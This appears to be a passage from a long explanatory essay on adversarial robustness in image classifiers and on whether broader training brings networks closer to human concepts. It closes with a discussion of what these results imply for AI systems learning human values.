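Zhang and colleagues accept that the method is useful for making networks easier to interpret and for generating images, but they object to treating human-looking gradients as evidence of robustness. A network can respond to cat-like shapes and still have other sensitivities that an attacker can exploit. Pictures of some of the features that raise a network's score for "cat" are therefore weak evidence about what else raises it.

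### Robust accuracy and its price

The usual source for comparisons is the benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, which tests networks with AutoAttack and accepts results from stronger attacks. The table combines its model tables with the RobustBench leaderboard from late 2020:

| Dataset and limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
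| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial training, published 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| | Best in the model tables, published 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | Best in the model tables | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Robustness appears to reduce accuracy very little in these rows because the best robust networks are much larger than the ordinary ones beside them. The best robust CIFAR-10 network also trained on 500 million images, nearly all of them synthetic. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made a fairer comparison by matching 184 robust networks to ordinary ones with the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Only two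 were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

About half the matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, while the other two figures barely change. The comparison also doesn't control for training data, so extra images may have made the loss look smaller for some robust networks.

This drop in accuracy is to be expected if Ilyas and colleagues are right. If fragile features help predict the labels, a network that gives them up has less information to use. Suppose the only robust clue in a set of images is right 90% of the time. A classifier restricted to that clue can't exceed 90% accuracy, even if thousands of fragile measurements together would have given it 99.9%.

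Schmidt and colleagues' statistical model suggests that ordinary accuracy may also fall because a network needs many more images to estimate the robust rule well. If so, the loss should shrink as the data grow, even if the features stay the same. On CIFAR-10, ordinary and robust accuracy both rose between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary accuracy going from 87% to 94%, but the networks and training methods also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

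Researchers are still finding ways to make networks more robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

### How far scale could go

To find out whether more computing would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They used image generators of varying quality and fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images as good as the real ones, one formula reduces to

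$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $L$ is the test loss, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. Larger networks reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, while $E$ stays constant. When the loss is converted to accuracy, the formula predicts that robustness on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%.

Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which the researchers equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced graphics processors. Their best network used more than $10^{21}$ operations. The prediction therefore extends the trend by up to nine orders of magnitude and assumes the same general method, so it is weak evidence of what a new method might achieve.

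A limit of 90% would make sense if some of the attacked images no longer showed what their labels said. To check, the researchers took the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which attacks had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified them, first with the perturbations and then without. On average they were right about 64% of the time on the perturbed versions and did about 25% better on the unaltered ones. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

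The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their labels. An image still counted as valid if two of four viewers (the three people and GPT-4) named the labelled class, or if one person did so with high confidence. Some invalid images showed nothing clear. For 39% of all the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so the flawed test images don't explain it. More than 70% of the network's errors were on images whose labels still fit.

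The close match between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but the only participants were three members of the research team. And because the perturbations targeted the network, the result doesn't show how people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

### When a small change alters the class

Adversarial training assumes that an image keeps its class under every allowed perturbation, but a low-contrast image may not. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph shows a horse at dusk, with a brightness of 24 against a background of 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 raises the mane and long tail by 6, so they disappear into the background. The attacker then darkens a branching shape above the head from 30 to 22. The shape looks like a pair of antlers and stands out more than the horse's body.

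Anyone who could make out the horse can now see a deer. But the change is within the limit, so adversarial training still uses the label "horse", and the benchmark counts "deer" as an error. A network is marked correct only if it ignores the antlers. Bartoldson and colleagues show a real perturbed test image that is labelled "horse" but no longer looks like one to people.

This is the reverse of the usual failure. Let $g(x)$ be the class that careful viewers would give image $x$, and $f(x)$ the network's answer:

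$$\text{Usual adversarial example:}\quad g(x+\delta)=g(x),\quad f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)$$

$$\text{Excessive invariance:}\quad g(x+\delta)\ne g(x),\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x)$$

In the first case the network's output changes because of something people consider irrelevant, and in the second it stays the same despite a change they consider decisive. Tramèr, Jacobsen and colleagues raised the second problem, called excessive invariance, in 2020 as a criticism of this kind of robustness. A benchmark can't detect excessive invariance if it is built on the assumption that labels never change within the limit, and it may even give higher scores to networks that have this problem.

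A different $\varepsilon$ wouldn't fix this. In bright sunlight, the horse might differ from the background by 100 steps, and a change of 8 could neither erase its mane nor draw convincing antlers. A limit low enough to protect the horse at dusk would still let the network use many fragile features in the bright photograph. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the general point that pixel distance treats all pixels alike, although people depend much more on some, such as those along edges.

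Pixel distance also exaggerates differences that people barely notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel changes values along a sharp black-and-white edge by as much as 255 steps, yet the object is the same. Fog also changes the pixels a great deal. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified only 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of disturbance, but fog is a serious exception for anyone who expected robust networks to see as people do.

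Borji would count any change that preserves the true class, including visible ones such as rotation and blur. This is closer to what people mean by recognising an object, but it makes the training set much harder to build, because someone would have to know which changes preserve the class of each image. A complete account of those changes would already define the intended concept.

He also cites human vision as proof that a system can be both accurate and robust. The wormholes and the invalid CIFAR-10 images qualify this, since small changes can mislead people too, but the 79.5% and 96.5% figures above suggest that people are still harder to fool than networks.

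### Robust networks compared with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and created images on which pairs of them disagreed. For example, they might search an image generator's inputs for a picture that one network confidently called a lion and the other a race car. The generator was trained on ImageNet, so its pictures contained object-like forms, though some looked strange. Sixty people took part, and ten of them chose between the two classes for each of 1,008 images.

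Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed around it. Predictions based on other people's majority answer were right 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on the images that all ten people classified the same way.

The two networks being compared always gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. That average is therefore not evidence of how far the networks are from people. An individual network could still score well above 50%. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's probabilities, that network reached about 86% or more. The result does show that none of the four was clearly more human than the others.

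The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks, which the researchers had not used to make the images:

| Pair of viewers | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A robust network and a person | 67.3% |
| Two robust networks | 67.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so these networks share something with people. But they agreed with each other no more than they did with people. If adversarial training had ruled out everything except the human concepts, the networks should also agree with each other, so this result suggests that the same kind of training can produce several different sets of categories. The images were chosen to make robust networks disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher.

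Reznik and colleagues attribute the result to the scope of the training objective. It requires stable answers within a small distance of the training photographs, but does not directly constrain where category boundaries lie further away. An unusual picture of a lion may be far from every training photograph in pixel distance, even though people classify it easily.

The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. The paper describes earlier experiments by Golan and colleagues that suggest adversarial training does have this effect. Using digits and CIFAR-10, they made images that a robust network and an ordinary one classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust one.

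Among the 17 networks, however, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree significantly more with people. A sample this small could miss a modest relationship, but the result gives no reason to expect that further gains on the benchmark will by themselves make a network's categories more like human ones.

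## Whether broader training has brought networks closer to human concepts

Adversarial training attacks a network as it learns, so that it comes to ignore fragile features. A simpler strategy is to train networks on data that covers much more of the world. In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, predicted that human-like features would then appear. Developers have since trained vision networks on hundreds or thousands of times as many images as ImageNet's training set contains, so there is now some evidence about whether he was right.

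### Shah's prediction

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview transcript, Shah argues that a system that only has to make predictions about a narrow range of data can use many features that people ignore because those features are poor guides to the rest of the world. Once training covers more of the world, such features stop helping, and Shah expected the system to rely on features broadly similar to ours. He said the late layers of image classifiers at the time often contained strange units, such as a detector for "lemon tennis balls".

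A small example shows how this could work. Suppose photographs come from ten equally large sources, and grass is a good sign of a cow in only one of them. The table gives the share of photographs that each clue classifies correctly:

| Clue | Meadow photographs | Each of nine other sources | All ten sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 95% | 50% | 54.5% |
| The animal's outline | 90% | 90% | 90% |

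A network trained only on the meadow photographs is most accurate when it relies on grass, while one trained on all ten sources is far more accurate when it relies on the outline. But if the network can tell which source a photograph comes from, it can use grass for the meadows and the outline for everything else. That rule is right 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the outline alone. Broad data therefore stops the grass shortcut from being the main rule, but a large network still gains a little accuracy by keeping it as a special case.

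The argument doesn't apply to a clue that works in every source, such as the faint pixel pattern imagined earlier.

Shah's own examples were more general than cows, and included objects, causes, agents, deception and three-dimensional space. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the classifiers of 2019 had no concept of 3D space. The interviewers asked why a learner would stop at human features instead of finding better ones. He answered that it would probably move beyond human features eventually, but would learn them first. He called this an intuition that he still hoped to turn into an argument.

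### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason why learners might pass through the same concepts. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, some summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that many different learners will converge on them. For example, a litre of gas has more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but after a short time anyone predicting what the gas will do can ignore almost everything about their starting positions and use its energy, volume and number of particles.

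A formal version sets two conditions for a summary $\Lambda$ of a system with parts $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid\Lambda)\approx\prod_i P(x_i\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda\approx g_i(x_i)\ \text{for every } i.$$

The first condition is that the parts are roughly independent once the summary is known. The second is that each part is enough to compute the summary with some function $g_i$. "Cow" comes fairly close to meeting both. The head, legs and tail each show that the animal is a cow, and once that is known, the head adds little information about the tail.

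However, a classifier learns only from photographs, which have regularities of their own. If one camera's software leaves the same compression pattern in every patch of an image, "taken with this camera" also meets both conditions. So even if the hypothesis is true, the summaries a network learns may not be the ones the labellers meant.

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two learners share a concept, it is almost entirely because the learners are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Goals matter too. In the essay's example, two programs can flip the squares of a six-by-six grid between black and white. One earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other earns points for a white rim and a black middle. If both programs must be short, the first will probably use "top half" and "bottom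 half" and the second "rim" and "middle", although they see the same grid. A program with no length limit might store a separate instruction for every square instead of using regions.

A reply to the essay agrees that learners need roughly the same environment, but argues that they don't need the same senses or goals if they are capable enough and their goals require general abilities. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as science advanced. A general learner needs nearly all of the natural concepts, though a narrow one may need only a few. Without them, the general learner would need enormous amounts of computation or data. Another reply puts both programs on the same grid, where each has to predict the other's moves and so has a reason to learn the other's regions.

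On this defence, odd features in an image classifier are weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, because sorting photographs into ten classes is a very narrow goal and both sides would expect some odd features. They disagree about capable systems with many different tasks, and the defender accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if those systems failed to converge.

Convergence could also lead to concepts that people lack. If the plumage patterns that birds can see and people can't are useful for telling species apart, a learner with the right sensors should find them too. The similarity between networks' concepts and people's might therefore rise and then fall.

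### Fifty-two models and ninety people

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images. These included sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs, noisy or low-contrast images, and pictures whose shape and texture conflict. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. The models had trained on between about one million and about one billion images.

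Training on more images improved accuracy more than any change of architecture. Standard CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images beat a vision transformer, a more powerful architecture, that was trained on only one million. The best vision transformer, trained on 14 million images, was more accurate than people on average across the 17 sets. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million, beat people by a wide margin. The human participants might have done better with more time.

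The researchers used error consistency to measure whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images, which accuracy doesn't show. Error consistency is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, corrected for chance in the same way as the earlier table of human guesses. Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of the images. If the actual figure is 76%, the error consistency is 0.25.

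On five of the 17 image sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and the shape–texture conflicts), the more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, did best among the models with large training sets, closely followed by standard CNNs trained on 940 million images. On sketches, some of these models shared more mistakes with people than with ordinary networks. On the other 12 sets, which included noise, rotation and changes of contrast, models could beat people, but the more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes.

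This second group is a success for anyone who wants good classifiers, but it is much weaker evidence of shared concepts, because a network may recognise noisy images so well by using information that people don't use. It also shows that a network can surpass human accuracy without first making the mistakes people make. Shah's picture of a path through human features might suggest that those mistakes would come first, but features and mistakes are different things, so this is only weak evidence against his picture.

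The models also made many of the same mistakes as one another, even when their architectures and training objectives differed. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the same shortcuts from similar data. As evidence, they report that errors were less consistent when one architecture was trained on two very different datasets than when two very different architectures were trained on the same dataset.

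Changing the training objective had mixed effects. Most networks that learned without labels performed much like those trained with labels. Three versions of a method called SimCLR did better on some distortions, but networks trained with labels did equally well when they received the same altered copies of each image. Stronger adversarial training consistently increased shape bias but made networks worse at handling random distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by 50%.

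### Size, variety or captions

Geirhos and colleagues' larger datasets also came from different sources, so their results don't show which kind of dataset richness helped, quantity or variety.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes of CLIP's good results. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of text in testing, and the loss function. Its contrastive loss rewards matching each image to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the batch.

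The researchers measured effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on a new test set beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ImageNet, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new set, and $\beta$ is the usual relation between the two for networks trained on ImageNet. Most such networks lost about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's procedure, while CLIP lost only 6. If a typical network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet gets 63% on the new set, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy gets 69%, the CLIP model's effective robustness is 6 points.

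To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They used CLIP's method to train one network on the images and text, and trained another on the same images with ordinary labels. The captions gave no clear advantage in effective robustness. They also trained a network on 15 million web images without text, then labelled the images by searching their captions for class names. This approach was about as accurate as CLIP's method on the same images, without using a language model.

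Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of CLIP's training images was the main cause of its robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use a broad range of images from the web without sorting them into consistent classes.

The best of the networks trained on recovered captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and captions might matter more for stronger models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Geirhos and colleagues found that CLIP's training method worked very poorly with a ResNet-50 on their unusual images, so the benefit seemed to depend on combining the method with a suitable architecture. They also had CLIP relabel ImageNet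 and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not make the network more robust.

Still, variety is the best-supported explanation for the improvement on new collections of natural photographs, and this part of Shah's prediction has held up best. Later training on narrower data can undo some of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as networks were trained further for a particular dataset, partly because they gained accuracy from features that worked less well on other data.

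### Shape and depth in a very large network

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a network with more than 300 times as many weights as AlexNet, trained on about four billion images. After further training on ImageNet, one version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time. The paper gives 96% for people and roughly 20–30% for most networks. Another version made the most human-like mistakes of any model tested until then on Geirhos and colleagues' images.

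Several things besides scale also change shape bias, so the 87% is weaker evidence that scale fixes networks' reliance on texture than it is sometimes taken to be. Training on repainted photographs, described earlier, raised shape bias from 22% to 81% in a network of ordinary size. Architecture also matters. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) tested a CNN whose filters each cover a much larger area than usual. Its shape bias was much higher than that of CNNs with small filters, perhaps because large filters can cover more of an outline at once.

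Shape bias does not always rise with model size. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that it was significantly lower in a CLIP-type model with about eight billion weights than in one with about five billion, even though the larger model was more accurate.

The 22-billion-weight network also provides a test of one of Shah's own examples, three-dimensional space. Its makers trained it only to classify whole images. They then froze its weights and trained a small additional program to estimate distances in driving scenes from its internal features, using laser measurements as the correct answers. The table shows how often the estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance:

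| Network | Simple linear readout | More complex decoder |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 65.2% | 87.1% |
| ViT-e, 4 billion weights | 68.7% | 88.8% |
| ViT-22B, 22 billion weights | 77.9% | 90.9% |

The last two networks were trained on the same images, so the gain between them comes from the increase in network size. ViT-L was trained on fewer images, and the developers conclude that more data helps too, although ViT-L is also a smaller network. The gain is largest for the linear readout, which suggests that larger networks make depth easier to extract.

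This is encouraging for Shah, since nobody had trained the networks to estimate depth. But it shows only that they represent information about depth, not that they use it to decide whether something is a cow. The additional program also needed laser measurements to find the information, and driving scenes have a regular layout that makes distances easier to guess.

The amount people see probably doesn't by itself explain why they develop human concepts. The network was trained on four billion images, more than 60 for every second a four-year-old has been awake.

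### Whether networks are converging

If some summaries of the world work better than others, different networks should become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as similar. They hypothesise that both kinds are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

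One measure of this agreement compares nearest neighbours. For each of 1,000 captioned pictures, a researcher could list the ten other pictures that a vision network places closest to it and the ten whose captions a language network places closest to its caption. Unrelated lists would share about 1% of their entries. A much larger overlap would mean that the two networks organise the pictures similarly.

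*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the result on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that work suggests that part of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which can arise more easily in larger models.

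Even if the networks do converge, it isn't clear what they converge on. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains, Huh and colleagues describe the shared model in terms of how often events occur together:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose 2% of scenes contain a cow, 10% contain grass, and 1.5% contain both. If cows and grass were unrelated, only 0.2% would contain both, so the actual rate is 7.5 times the expected one, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2. A network that captured this perfectly would place "cow" close to "grass". People know about this association too, but it is also what leads a classifier to miss cows in barns. A network can agree with people about which things occur together without having learned whether "cow" refers to the animal or the grass.

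*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a closely related problem, which philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem. If an animal has a certain internal state whenever it sees a cow, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, that state might stand for "cow" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly stand for "cow or dimly lit horse". We can't tell which from correlations alone. The paper suggests also studying how a system uses its representations in particular tasks.

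Image and language networks may also converge because they learn from overlapping records of human life. People took the photographs and wrote the text, mostly about things that interest them. Convergence for this reason would be good news for anyone who wants networks to have human concepts, but it would be poor evidence that any learner would find the same ones. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation.

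Instead of waiting for convergence, researchers can fit networks directly to people's judgements of similarity, as Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) did in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Such judgements can provide information that class labels leave out. If someone sees a cow in a meadow, a cow in a barn and an empty meadow, and picks the empty meadow as the odd one out, that answer is evidence against classifying by grass. It isn't evidence against using a faint pattern that appears in both cow photographs, because a network using the pattern would give the same answer.

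### Ordinary images, unusual images and attacks

Broader training has had very different effects on the three kinds of agreement that matter here:

| Images | Evidence | What probably made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Models often matched or beat people by 2021; ImageNet accuracy was levelling off by 2023 | More data and larger networks |
| Unusual images | In 2021, the best models were more accurate than people on most of 17 sets, but their mistakes still differed on 12 | More varied data, with some help from architecture |
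| Images under attack | On CIFAR-10, ordinary training with 500,000 extra images gave 0% robust accuracy in 2019; adversarial training had reached 73.7% by 2024 | Training on attacked images, helped by larger networks and more data |

The last row comes from the experiments of Carmon and colleagues and the benchmark figures described earlier. The studies of CLIP and of the 52 models did not measure resistance to attacks. Geirhos and colleagues chose to test only distortions that were not designed to fool a network, and Fang and colleagues tested only natural changes, such as a new location or a different way of collecting photographs. Good results in those studies are therefore not evidence that CLIP resists attacks. There is reason to doubt that it does, because it confidently matches the static to a bedroom.

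The pattern fits the example with the ten sources, where variety makes grass less useful but doesn't make a fragile feature less useful if it works in all ten. Carmon and colleagues found that extra photographs do help once the training objective includes attacks.

Shah's prediction has therefore held up well for features that fail on other photographs, but so far it has held up badly for features that fail only under adversarial attack. A defender could answer that image classification is still a narrow task, and that a system that also had to move around and handle objects would be more likely to learn stable features. That may be true, but we can't test it by training on larger collections of still images.

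### From cows to human values

Much of the interest in this question comes from people who worry about more powerful AI systems. Such a system, if it chooses its own actions, will need to judge which outcomes people would want, and it will probably learn to do this from examples. A shortcut in that judgement could do far more harm than a misclassified image. Two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed in 2018 about how hard it would be to make machine learning robust enough.

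The image results give some support to optimists, who think the remaining gaps could close with more computing and better methods. Researchers can now explain many adversarial examples by fragile features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, though such examples once seemed to show that networks were doing something entirely alien. After a network has had strong adversarial training, the changes that fool it often start to make sense to people. For example, an attack on a robust digit classifier may delete part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4.

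They also point to image generators. A programmer writing rules for drawing a face might well forget the nostrils, but image generators that learn from photographs don't. Writers on AI risk used to warn that a system might learn nearly everything people value but miss one essential part, with disastrous results. Perhaps a system that learns about values from a great deal of human writing wouldn't miss that part either.

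Critics answer that producing a typical face is much easier than finding the best possible plan. A generator stays close to its training examples, while a planner searches for the highest-scoring option, even if it is unlike anything in the training data. A scoring measure that is almost always right on ordinary cases can be badly wrong on the options this search selects.

Some geometry shows how large the difference can be. Take points in 500 dimensions that lie on either of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The correct rule is simply to measure the distance from the centre. Suppose a classifier uses this score instead, and calls a point "outer" if the score is above 1:

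$$s(x)=0.3\sum_{i=1}^{250}x_i^2+1.2\sum_{i=251}^{500}x_i^2.$$

For a random point, the two halves nearly balance. A point on the inner sphere scores about 0.75 and one on the outer sphere about 1.27, so the classifier gets both right. It gets fewer than one in 100 million random points wrong, so ordinary testing would almost certainly find no errors. But every axis meets one of the spheres at points the classifier gets wrong. The inner point with $x_{500}=1$ and zeros elsewhere scores 1.2, and the outer point with $x_1=1.3$ and zeros elsewhere scores only 0.51. Searching the inner sphere for the highest score would lead directly to the first kind of mistake.

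Adversarial training is hard to apply to plans. With photographs, engineers can assume that changing each colour value by up to 8 steps leaves the label the same. They can't assume that any small change to a plan is safe, because changing one word in an instruction can turn a good plan into a terrible one. Engineers could ask people to judge each altered plan, but this would be slow. Some perturbations also change what people see, which suggests that a search might find weak points in people's judgement too.

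Some people doubt that the boundary between good and bad plans is smooth enough for any learner to capture. A tiny change in a business plan can decide whether the company survives, so errors near the boundary may be unavoidable and need not show a flaw in machine learning. Others reply that the worry is about plans that a learned measure might rate highly even though people could easily recognise them as bad.

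Better labels may not be enough either. KataGo, a program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself, trained with an exact rule for who won each game, but other programs have still found strategies that beat it. The lack of a clear definition of success therefore can't be the whole explanation for this kind of weakness.

With values, people also disagree about what the labels should be. Researchers tested the 22-billion-weight network on photographs of celebrities labelled "attractive" or not, and the labels were unevenly distributed between men and women. Larger networks were more accurate, but size alone did not reduce the imbalance in their answers. The researchers weren't surprised, because they had trained the classifier to reproduce the labels. If the intended concept is what people would judge after careful thought, a network that matches the recorded judgements more closely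 may be learning the wrong concept. Wentworth has been more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are.

People also disagree about timing. Ten years passed between the pictures that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" and the network with a shape bias of 87%, and adversarial attacks still work. Pessimists say a similar delay in learning human values would be too long if the first very powerful systems learned the wrong ones. Shah told AI Impacts that he expected systems to improve gradually and to fail in smaller ways first, which would give researchers time to correct them. When the interviewers asked about failures people might not recognise, he said it would be strange to miss them, but that he had no particular argument why it couldn't happen.
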